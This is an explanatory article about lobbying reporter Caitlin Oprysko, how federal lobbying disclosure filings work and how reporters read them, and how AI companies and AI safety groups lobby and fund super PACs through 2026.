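# Caitlin Oprysko: lobbying reporter and author of Politico's Influence newsletter

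## Caitlin Oprysko's career

Caitlin Oprysko is a Washington journalist who reports on lobbying. At Politico, she wrote Influence, a daily newsletter about the lobbying industry. Bloomberg News hired her in March 2026 to cover the same subject, according to *Bloomberg hires Oprysko to cover lobbying* (Roush, 2026), a short notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. The notice seems to be the only substantial public account of her earlier career.

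Her beat matters to anyone following AI policy because AI companies now spend heavily on lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog group's reporting arm, describes a jump in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying that quarter, more than any other Big Tech firm, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though Meta also lobbies on many issues besides AI. Much of this lobbying happens in private, through meetings with committee staff or suggested changes to a draft bill. People who follow AI policy only through hearings and signed laws will learn late, or never, which companies asked for what, while lobbying reporters try to find out sooner.

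### From ABC News to the lobbying beat

Oprysko graduated from the University of Georgia. The earliest job Roush mentions was on the social desk of ABC News's Washington bureau, where she monitored social media for news in the areas the bureau covered and chose images and video for broadcasts. She also did some reporting, pitching her own stories and working with colleagues on breaking news.

In 2016 Oprysko joined Politico Pro as a web producer. Pro is a subscription service for people whose work depends on what the government does, and it covers particular policy areas in more detail than a general reader would want. Politico launched it in 2011 to help decision-makers understand "the business of government", in the words of *Influence Reporter*, a 2026 Politico job advertisement. A web producer in a newsroom like this usually prepares other people's stories for publication by building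 the page, adding links and pictures, and checking the headline.

She also worked on Pro's Legislative Compass team, which followed bills through Congress. Roush says Oprysko covered an omnibus spending bill, the farm bill and several appropriations bills from their introduction until they reached the president's desk. An appropriations bill lets federal agencies spend money for a year. Congress is supposed to pass twelve of these annually but rarely does so on time, and it often combines many of them into a single omnibus. The farm bill, which Congress renews roughly every five years, sets crop subsidies, crop insurance and food aid for poor households.

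A reporter who follows a bill like that from start to finish has to reread the text each time it changes, whether in committee, on the floor of either chamber, or when the House and Senate settle their differences. This is good preparation for covering lobbyists, because interest groups know that a provision that would fail by itself can become law as part of a spending bill, which Congress is under heavy pressure to pass. However, Roush describes the work only as coverage of the bills and does not mention lobbying.

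Oprysko then became a breaking news reporter and covered the 2018 midterm elections, the 2020 election and the period between them. She later moved from quick stories on changing subjects to lobbying, a beat where a reporter returns to the same sources for years, and took over Influence. Roush does not give a date for the move.

### Influence and its readers

People in Washington call the lobbying industry K Street, after a street where many of its firms had offices. Bloomberg Government's *Hoyer’s Exit Leaves K Street Without Top Democratic Ally on Hill* (2026) uses the term in reporting that Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat who had served in the House since 1981, would not run again. Hoyer was valuable to business groups partly because he had many former aides and contacts in lobbying. The article also describes the K Street Project, a campaign in which House Republican leaders, above all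 Tom DeLay of Texas, pressured lobbying groups to gain their loyalty. A good part of Influence covers people who have just moved between government and lobbying jobs, a practice known in Washington as the revolving door.

Politico started the newsletter in 2011. The most detailed description of it is a hostile article by Thomas Frank, *In This Corner of Washington, the Only Ideology Is ‘Money’*, published in The Nation in July 2016. Frank quotes the first edition, in which Politico promised readers "the must-read crib sheet for Washington's influence class". The newsletter came out in the afternoon and consisted of brief, matter-of-fact items. Many were personnel notices, such as one that the law and lobbying firm K&L Gates had hired its fourth former member of Congress. Others announced new clients or reported on parties and fundraisers and named those who came. One was about a Democratic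 member of Congress who planned a fundraiser at a Beyoncé concert, with tickets at $3,500 a pair for political action committees, through which companies and other groups give money to campaigns. When a Capitol Hill restaurant popular for fundraisers was about to close, Influence ran stories about its better days, at least one of them from a reader.

Frank objected mainly to the newsletter's tone, which he found smug and too fond of the powerful. He thought it treated the sale of political access like the social life of a pleasant small town. He also pointed to its sponsors. For a week in mid-2016 the Federation of American Hospitals, a trade group, paid for messages in Influence, and the newsletter covered the federation's fiftieth-anniversary party in the Capitol and named important guests. Frank offered no evidence that the sponsorship bought the coverage, but readers have reason to wonder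 whether it did when a publication sells space to the organisations it reports on.

Frank's own examples support a more balanced view of Influence than the one he gives. One item revealed that the hospital industry was behind a group that claimed to lobby for ordinary citizens against large insurers. Frank does not say whether the sponsoring federation had any part in it. Another item concerned a group that had spent large sums attacking the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices lenders. Some of the group's protesters, questioned outside a hearing, reportedly said they were day labourers paid to attend. Influence also revealed that two expert witnesses had given Congress nearly identical written statements. None of these items would have pleased the people in them, and an outsider would have struggled to discover such things alone. The gossip may even help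 with this kind of reporting, since lobbyists talk to a reporter they read every day. Frank was writing in the year Oprysko joined Politico as a web producer, so his portrait is not evidence for or against her editions.

Several reporters wrote Influence before Oprysko did. Anna Palmer was a co-author before she became Politico's senior Washington correspondent, and a biography from Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy calls the newsletter a must-read on K Street. Palmer's first Washington job was as lobbying reporter for a different industry newsletter also called Influence, according to Aspen Ideas Festival's *Anna Palmer*, and she later covered lobbying for Legal Times and Roll Call. Isaac Arnsdorf, who had reported on energy markets for Bloomberg News in London and New York, wrote Politico's daily lobbying newsletter before leaving for the investigative outlet ProPublica in 2017,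 according to PolitiFact's *Isaac Arnsdorf*.

Marianne LeVine's career most resembles Oprysko's. She too worked for Politico Pro, where she covered labour policy, including rules on overtime pay and retirement advice. She then moved to the lobbying beat, co-authored Influence, and later covered the Senate before joining The Washington Post in April 2023, according to Stanford Humanities Center's *Marianne LeVine*. Theodoric Meyer also covered lobbying for Politico, after working on its West Wing Playbook newsletter, but it is unclear from the Talking Biz News notice of his move whether he wrote Influence too.

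The lobbying industry was doing very well by the end of Oprysko's time at Politico. Holland & Knight's *Trump 2.0 Unleashes a Gusher on K Street* (2026) summarizes a Politico article of the same name, published that January, about a banner year for Washington lobbying firms. The law firm's own lobbying revenue rose about 10%, from $49.7 million in 2024 to $54.6 million in 2025. One cause, according to the article, was uncertainty over AI regulation; others were tariffs, the future of tax credits for renewable energy, and efforts to make living costs more affordable. The summary does not name the article's author, so it gives no basis for crediting Oprysko, but it describes her beat two months before news of her departure.

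### The move to Bloomberg

Roush reported on 24 March 2026 that Bloomberg News had hired Oprysko from Politico to cover lobbying. He credited the news to Lachlan Cartwright of Breaker, a newsletter about the media business.

Bloomberg already had reporters covering related subjects. *Bloomberg hires Reilly to cover tax policy* (Roush, 2025) reports that its Washington bureau hired Caitlin Reilly in June 2025 for the Capitol Influence team, to cover discussions of tax in Congress, the White House, company boardrooms and K Street. Oprysko may have joined the same team, but the notice of her hiring does not say so or give a starting date. No Bloomberg story under her name had turned up by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that she had not published any, because much of Bloomberg's journalism is behind a paywall.

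Politico's advertisement for an Influence reporter is dated 25 March, the day after Roush's notice. On 31 March, Roush (2026) reported in *Politico taps Yu as influence and lobbying editor* that Politico had given the job to Annie Yu, until then a deputy editor on its Congress team. Yu had joined in 2018 as the newsroom's first director of engagement, running the team that took its journalism to social media and other outside platforms, and had moved to Congress coverage in 2025. The announcement does not specify whether the editor's post was new or who would write the newsletter.

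Politico's job advertisement describes the work better than either personnel notice, although it describes an ideal candidate. Politico wanted someone to cover lobbying, money and Washington's "unelected power structure", write Influence, and produce original reporting for the rest of the organisation. The reporter would break news of K Street hires and work with other desks so that stories about influence also reached people who didn't read the newsletter. Applicants needed several years of relevant experience and a record of winning sources on a competitive beat.

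Frank, who had read plenty of hiring notices in Influence ten years earlier, would have found some of this familiar. But the advertised job also involves finding stories in "seemingly routine" lobbying reports and filings with the Federal Election Commission, the agency that collects campaign finance records. These documents are public and mostly dull, and a reporter has to know what an ordinary one looks like to notice an odd one.

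## How lobbying disclosure works and how reporters use it

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), which Congress passed in 1995 and strengthened in 2007, requires most of the lobbying records that reporters read. People who are paid to lobby Congress or the executive branch must register and report regularly on their clients, the issues they lobby on, and the money they earn or spend. The act does not limit lobbying itself. Lobbyists file electronically, and anyone can search the filings online.

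### Who must register and what they file

The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate jointly issue the official instructions, *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one "lobbying contact" for a paying client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying contact is a conversation, letter or email meant to influence a covered official on a client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff, the political appointees who run agencies, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants, even very senior ones, are not covered.

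The same person must meet both parts of the test. In the guidance's example, one lawyer at a firm contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while her colleague spends 25% of his time on it but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

Small operations are exempt too. A lobbying firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. These thresholds date from January 2025 and will next change in January 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. Everyone else has 45 days to register, starting when a client hires a lobbyist to make contacts or when the lobbyist makes a second contact, whichever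 comes first.

| Filing | Who files it | Deadline | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration (LD-1) | A lobbying firm, once for each client; an organisation with in-house lobbyists, once | Within 45 days | Client, lobbyists, their former government posts, expected issues |
| Quarterly report (LD-2) | Every registrant; firms file one for each client | 20 January, April, July and October | Income or expenses, issues, chambers and agencies contacted, active lobbyists |
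| Contribution report (LD-203) | Every registrant, and each listed lobbyist separately | 30 January and 30 July | Donations of $200 or more to federal candidates and parties, payments for events honouring officials |

Deadlines that fall on a weekend or holiday move to the next working day. Lobbyists must file a contribution report even if they gave nothing, because they also use it to certify that they know Congress's rules on gifts and travel and have not knowingly broken them.

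### A new client: Fierce and Anthropic

On 1 December 2025 Kirk Blalock of Fierce Government Relations, a Washington lobbying firm, signed a registration for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) gives 1 November as its effective date, so the firm filed about two weeks before the deadline. A firm can work for a client for more than six weeks before it has to disclose the work publicly, so a reporter competing for news of K Street hires can get the story well before then from a good source.

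After the names and addresses, the filing lists six lobbyists and their former government jobs. The law requires firms to disclose any covered post a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. Jake Vreeburg, whose entry is the longest, had been policy director for Representative Elise Stefanik and for the House Republican Conference, and had worked at the National Security Council. Patrick Clifton was a special assistant to President Trump from 2017 to 2019. Kate Hull and Mike Chappell had worked for Republican members of Congress. A reporter could fairly write that Anthropic had hired a team with strong Republican connections while Republicans held the White House and both chambers.

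The list still needs checking. Only Clifton's entry has dates, so a reader cannot tell from the form how recent the other connections are. Hull's job with Senator Bill Cohen, who left the Senate in 1997, is older than the law requires firms to disclose. Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick have identical entries, which list a post at the Education Department followed by White House titles. A phone call would settle whether they had the same career or someone copied a line by mistake.

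In the issues section, Fierce selected the codes for the computer industry and for energy, then listed America's AI Action Plan (the Trump administration's AI strategy), AI safety and governance, national security, export controls, power generation and transmission, permitting and infrastructure. It named no bill. The combination suggests that Anthropic cared about electricity for data centres as well as rules for AI, but "export controls" could describe lobbying for stricter limits on chip sales or for looser ones. The form has no space for the client's position or the fee. Fierce first had to report its income from Anthropic in its next quarterly report, due on 20 January 2026. A reporter would have to ask sources to learn why Anthropic chose this firm or what it wanted from the administration.

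### A quarter's spending: OpenAI

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025. It lists OpenAI as both registrant and client, which marks it as an in-house report. The company reported $890,000 in lobbying expenses.

It had spent $920,000 in the previous quarter, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), so spending fell by about 3%, which is hardly newsworthy. Registrants give good-faith estimates rounded to the nearest $10,000, so the real fall could have been anywhere from about $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's spending fell from $1.9 million to $1.4 million over the same period, which is a large enough drop to ask about, though the figures don't show the reason for it.

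The rest of the report has a page for each general issue. Under the computer industry code, OpenAI listed AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright, and reported contacting the House, the Senate and the White House Office. The copyright page lists only the House and Senate, and only two of the company's four lobbyists, Meghan Dorn and Matt Rimkunas. The science and technology page adds privacy as a subject and two departments, Commerce and Labor. Labor is the least expected contact and could be a lead, since it isn't clear from the subjects on that page why an AI company went there. The report doesn't name the officials contacted. It also gives only one spending total, so readers can't work out how much OpenAI spent on copyright.

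OpenAI named no bill either. The Clerk of the House tells registrants, in guidance that does not have the force of law, to give bill numbers when they lobby on a bill and to describe the issue well enough that a reader needs no other document to understand it. "Artificial intelligence, copyright" falls well short of that. OpenAI's lobbyists may have discussed policy without referring to a bill, or the company may have been vague. Other companies' filings can be more useful. Axios found that Google had lobbied on at least a dozen bills on AI and children's online safety in the same quarter. A reporter can use a bill number to find every other client that listed it.

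Registrants have to disclose a lobbyist's former government posts only once for each client, on the registration or on the first quarterly report that adds the lobbyist. A beginner could therefore misread the empty boxes for those posts beside the four names as showing that OpenAI's lobbyists had never worked in government. A reporter would have to find the earlier filing to check.

### Adding up the money

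Suppose a company spends $300,000 in a quarter on its own lobbying staff and pays two outside firms $60,000 and $40,000. Its quarterly report must show $400,000, because an organisation with in-house lobbyists has to include what it pays to outside firms. The two firms also report their fees as income in their own filings. Someone who adds up the three reports gets $500,000 and has counted $100,000 twice.

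The correct total for a company's lobbying spending is the figure the company itself reports. But if a company has no in-house lobbyists and files no report of its own, reporters have to add up what its outside firms report. Anyone comparing two companies needs to check which situation applies to each.

Trade associations create the same problem. A company that files its own report must include the share of its membership dues that an association spends on lobbying, and the association also reports that money. If the company above also paid $20,000 in such dues, its total would rise to $420,000, and the same $20,000 would also appear in the association's report. This double counting makes totals for a whole industry less reliable than totals for one company.

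Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026) put all federal lobbying spending in 2025 at a record $5.3 billion, of which $2.84 billion went to outside firms. Its note on methods does not explain whether the analysts subtracted those fees from the clients' own totals, so the $5.3 billion may count them twice. The firms' revenue is safer to quote, although subcontracting between firms can cause some double counting there too.

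Organisations can also choose between accounting methods. Some may use definitions from tax law, which, unlike the LDA's own definition, count lobbying of state governments and campaigns to get the public to contact politicians. Two companies that did the same things could therefore report different totals, and the only sign of the difference in method would be the box each had ticked.

### What the filings leave out

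Disclosure forms omit much of what people in Washington do to influence policy. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) describes as largely exempt social media influencers, former lawmakers who advise clients on strategy, paid grassroots campaigns, public relations, polling and focus groups. Lobbyists told the outlet that such methods were a growing part of major campaigns, while Congress had shown little interest in changing the law.

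The exemptions follow from the definition of a lobbyist. A former senator does not have to register if he tells a company which committee members to approach, and how, but never contacts an official himself. If the company's in-house lobbyists use his advice to prepare for their meetings, the company should include his fee in its quarterly total but need not name him. Similarly, if a chief executive flies in to see officials but spends less than a fifth of her time on lobbying, the company must count the cost of her trip but does not list her as a lobbyist.

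Spending on advertising is easier to hide. In one of the Clerk of the House's examples, a company wants a new bypass and pays one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging residents to contact their representatives. Only the cost of the plan counts as lobbying, though the advertising space could easily cost more. Campaigns like this are often called grassroots lobbying, even when a company pays for them entirely.

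Reporters fill some of these gaps with interviews. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying of the Office of the US Trade Representative rose by more than 220% in 2025, and lobbyists told its reporters that President Trump's tariffs were the main reason. The analysis counted filings that named the office, although the article describes the increase as one in "lobbying visits". A filing can name an agency after one phone call or fifty meetings, so the count is a much better measure of how many clients were interested than of how hard they pushed. Nadeam Elshami, a lobbyist at Brownstein Hyatt, also told the reporters something no form would contain, that AI came up in calls with clients from every industry. He has an interest in saying so, since his firm sells advice on AI policy, but a reporter can test the claim against new registrations.

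### How far to trust the filings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying filings every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), auditors took 101 quarterly reports from the year to June 2025, interviewed the lobbyists responsible and asked for supporting documents. They estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports. The figure was lower for other details, such as the agencies contacted (81%) and the people who had lobbied (80%). Lobbyists are not legally required to keep such documents, so a missing one does not mean the report was wrong.

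The results were worse for former government posts. The auditors searched lobbying firms' websites and LegiStorm, a commercial database of congressional staff, for jobs that lobbyists should have disclosed. They estimated that about 22% of quarterly reports listed someone whose past posts may not have been properly disclosed. The margin of error is up to nine percentage points. Reporters covering the revolving door therefore have good reason to look up every new lobbyist's career separately. The auditors also compared 160 contribution reports with federal campaign finance data and estimated that 7% left out at least one donation.

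Enforcement is mild. The Clerk and the Secretary write to lobbyists who miss a filing or get one wrong, and refer those who do not respond within 60 days to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. That office received 12,391 referrals for missing reports for 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the required reports in about 46% of those cases. Many of the unresolved cases involve people who have since left the firm. Knowingly breaking the law can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and doing so corruptly can bring five years in prison, but officials did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal action against a lobbyist in 2025.

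The audit's biggest limitation is that it starts from reports lobbyists have already filed. The law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered and did not, or to check whether registrants disclosed all their lobbying. High compliance among registered lobbyists is therefore no evidence about unregistered ones.

### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

Companies and wealthy people also try to influence policy through elections, and the records for that are separate. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the name of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year. Because these reports are periodic, the public may not learn about donations from the last weeks of a campaign until after the vote. Lobbyists' own contribution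 reports cover gifts to candidates, parties and politicians' committees, but not to super PACs.

A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that can lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main purpose. Its public tax return shows its spending and its leaders' pay, but generally not its donors. Election law can require the group to name people who gave money specifically to influence a federal election, but those who gave to its general work usually stay anonymous. The group can also donate to a super PAC, which then reports the group as the donor, not the people who funded it.

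LDA filings identify a few of these backers. A registration must name any outside organisation that pays more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning or supervising it, unless the client lists that organisation as a member or contributor on its website. The rule does not cover organisations that only give money, or individual donors. Foundation money is easier to trace because foundations must list their grants in their public tax returns, though these often appear a year or more after the grants are paid.

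## How AI companies and advocacy groups entered the lobbying beat

An outside firm's registration to lobby for Anthropic took effect on 23 January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, registered in-house lobbyists before either company did. Its registration took effect on 11 September 2023, and OpenAI's on 3 October. Anthropic relied on outside firms until its in-house registration took effect on 19 March 2024.

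Registration dates show when an organisation began to use lobbyists, which can be later than its first attempt to influence policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already come to Washington to support broad AI regulation. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasts that position with the company's later efforts to avoid such regulation.

### The first hires and the fellows story

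OpenAI soon added outside firms. DLA Piper began lobbying for it in October 2023 and Akin Gump on 21 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (2023). Akin Gump's team included Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who was then running the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI. The firm registered on 22 December, a month after it started work, and Bloomberg Law published its story four days later.

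ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page in a database built from lobbying filings, lists two lobbyists and four bills from OpenAI's early outside lobbying. The bills covered subjects including deceptive AI content in elections and how federal agencies manage AI risks. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico sponsored one of them, the CREATE AI Act, and one of the lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been Heinrich's senior policy adviser. The database does not show whether Samp discussed the bill with his old office, but a reporter could see from it which bill to ask about. OpenAI's own report two years later did not include that detail.

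Heinrich's office also featured in one of the first big stories about AI influence in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

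Critics feared that the network was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. Lazzaro went further, presenting the fellowships as Silicon Valley influencing the government from the inside. The funding and placements give reason for concern about conflicts of interest, but they do not show that any fellow's advice favoured OpenAI or Anthropic. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries. Lobbying filings would not have revealed it, since the fellows worked inside the offices instead of lobbying them. Lazzaro does not name Politico's reporter, and nothing connects the story with Oprysko.

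Ordinary lobbying was growing quickly at the same time. In *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024), Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favours AI regulation, counted 323 lobbyists hired to lobby the White House on AI in the first quarter of 2023. By the fourth quarter, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI, there were 931.

### What AI safety groups lobby for

AI safety groups describe their concerns in lobbying filings much more openly than AI companies do. One quarterly report for January to March 2026 lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among its issues. The report appears to concern the AI Policy Network, an AI safety group, because the Congress.wiki lobbying database page *AI Policy Network Inc* has almost the same wording and also names former Republican congressman Chris Stewart as a lobbyist.

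The phrase about superintelligence appears under the codes for defence, trade and science, alongside more conventional business. The report lists fourteen bills, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Chip Security Act. Several others concern the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. Under the budget code, the lobbyists sought money for research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they pursue other goals). They also wanted Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, and to establish it in law.

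This is much more informative than OpenAI's "artificial intelligence, copyright", but it doesn't show which of the fourteen bills the group supported. The six lobbyists contacted only Congress. They included former aides to Republicans and Democrats, among them people who had worked for Nancy Pelosi, John Fetterman and Blumenthal.

The AI Policy Network reported $130,000 across four filings through Skyline Capitol, one of its lobbying firms, according to Congress.wiki. That is small compared with the nearly $2 million Anthropic spent in a single quarter of 2026, but it covers only one firm and may understate the group's total spending.

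### Counting the lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted AI lobbyists in *Generative Influence*, a later Public Citizen report. They searched House lobbying records for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and included everyone who had lobbied on any of these subjects during the year. The number stayed at around 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then rose to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, which was 26% of all federal lobbyists.

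A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one filing counts the same as one who worked on nothing else, so the 26% measures how widely the subject had spread. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had 51 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than Amazon. The search also misses people, since a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" might have spent the whole quarter on data centres. Some of the growth may come from a change in vocabulary, because companies lobbied on subjects such as self-driving cars before most people called that AI.

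Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counted five times. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

The report says this surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Its data cannot establish that because they show only who lobbied on AI, not what those groups wanted or whether they got it. Some companies also lobby for tighter limits on AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and pressed the White House and Congress to keep copyright protections strong. That figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes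 Ahead*, by Kate Ackley, John Woolley and Ava Mandoli.

### Counting the money

Ackley and her colleagues estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. They searched filings for a long list of keywords, some as broad as "big data" and "robotics", and added up the firms' income. Filings do not split fees by issue, so a client's whole payment for help with taxes, trade and AI could count as AI income. The total therefore overstates spending on AI alone.

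The total also leaves out in-house lobbying, where companies such as Meta and OpenAI spend much of their lobbying money. It excludes unregistered advice too, such as the help with AI messaging that the firm Forbes Tate Partners gave TurbineOne, a defence AI company.

The companies' own quarterly totals, which include outside firms' fees, are better for following OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
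| --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| All of 2025 | $3.1 million | Nearly $3 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| April–June 2026 | Nearly $2 million | $1.2 million |

Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* provides the annual figures. Two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, provide the quarterly ones. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of the three companies' spending in the second quarter, but the combined figure does not show how much of the later increase was theirs.

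Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration explain only some of its lobbying spending, which had already more than quadrupled in 2025, before most of them happened. In early 2026 the company was fighting the Pentagon over which military uses of its models it would allow, and its filing for that quarter listed defence procurement and "acceptable use policy" among the topics. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline. Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the White House, Commerce and the Treasury that quarter.

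Anthropic also chose its firms to cover both parties. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Republican lobbyists founded two of them, Acquia Group and Continental Strategy, while Tower 19 and Avenue Solutions lean Democratic. Avenue Solutions mostly represents health care clients, and it registered to lobby for Anthropic around the time the company launched a health care product.

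### Oprysko's story on the boom

Only one story about AI lobbying can be firmly credited to Oprysko, though she may have written more on the subject in the daily newsletter she produced at Politico. Bloomberg Law published the story on 24 June 2026, within three months of the news that Bloomberg had hired her. Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm whose founder she quotes in the story, reprinted it on its website.

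In *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, Oprysko (2026) reported that K Street earned more than $53 million from AI-related lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier. More than 100 organisations had hired lobbyists for the first time. The numbers came from a Bloomberg Government analysis of filings.

Her $53 million is not comparable with the figures from Ackley and her colleagues. A 36% rise to $53 million implies that firms earned about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, but the earlier article described $37.2 million, in the fourth quarter of 2025, as a record. Bloomberg Government probably used a broader definition of AI lobbying the second time, though the story does not explain the method. The 36% is still usable because it compares figures within one analysis.

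According to the story, many of the newcomers were not trying to pass or block any particular bill. Some hoped to sell AI tools to the government and hired lobbyists to introduce them to procurement officials, while others only wanted to know what was coming. Coretsu, a little-known startup that makes AI tools for government, paid five firms $610,000 in the quarter, second only to Microsoft among clients of outside lobbyists. Character AI, whose users design AI characters to talk to, paid one firm $40,000. Because the rising totals include spending by clients like these, they are an imperfect measure of opposition to regulation.

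Oprysko also reported that Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 in the quarter and OpenAI paid them $330,000. This was about a third of each company's total, which was $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI. Anthropic had hired three more firms since the start of the year, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump.

Apart from the filings and an opinion poll, her evidence came from people in the business. She quoted four lobbyists and the founder of Coretsu, but nobody from an AI safety or consumer group. Bruce Mehlman, whose firm earned the most from AI work, told her that no issue in more than two decades had generated greater bipartisan interest among policymakers, a claim his firm profits from when companies believe it. Three of the four lobbyists had also spoken to Ackley and her colleagues, so the two articles are not fully independent evidence of lobbyists'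 views.

### From lobbying to elections

By then the contest over AI policy had moved into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, launched in August 2025. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Leading the Future works through two affiliates, American Mission in Republican primaries and Think Big in Democratic ones.

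Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future had $125 million to spend and that its affiliates had already spent more than $5.1 million. Leading the Future's total receipts later passed $140 million. Meta was planning to put $65 million into its own super PACs.

In response, two former members of Congress formed Public First Action: Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, the Republican who also lobbies on superintelligence. The 501(c)(4) group campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. It has three affiliated committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. It has raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. When he announced the total, Carson said the political risk for leaders now lay in ignoring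 public demand for safeguards.

The two networks clashed over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, a state bill that would make large AI developers disclose their safety protocols. Think Big spent $118,350 against him in one week during an early round of advertising, according to *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, argued that his legislation would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation.

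Winsome Marketing's *Big Tech's AI Civil War Just Went Political* reports that Public First Action spent $450,000 to support Bores, but it is a marketing company's blog post and a weak source for a campaign finance figure. Both accounts were written before the vote and do not include the final spending or the result. The two sums are from different points in the campaign, so they do not show which side spent more.

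Soon after the advertisements began, Transformer also reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering weakening the RAISE Act. The timing alone is not evidence that the advertisements influenced her. If they did, the spending would have affected state law before anyone voted, and counting primary wins and losses would not measure that effect.

### Arguments over the money

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance law, estimates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-money groups ahead of the midterms. It argues that spending on this scale lets a few people with a financial interest in AI drown out everyone else, and compares the spending with the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign against regulation. The estimate covers Anthropic as well as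 OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz. These donors disagree about regulation, so the $180 million does not measure how much the industry spent to prevent it.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That was an exaggeration, given that Public First Action had raised $80 million. The Center for AI Policy, another AI safety group, makes a narrower complaint in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*. It accepts that businesses should explain their needs to lawmakers, but accuses Big Tech of trying to block every mandatory safeguard rather than helping to improve them.

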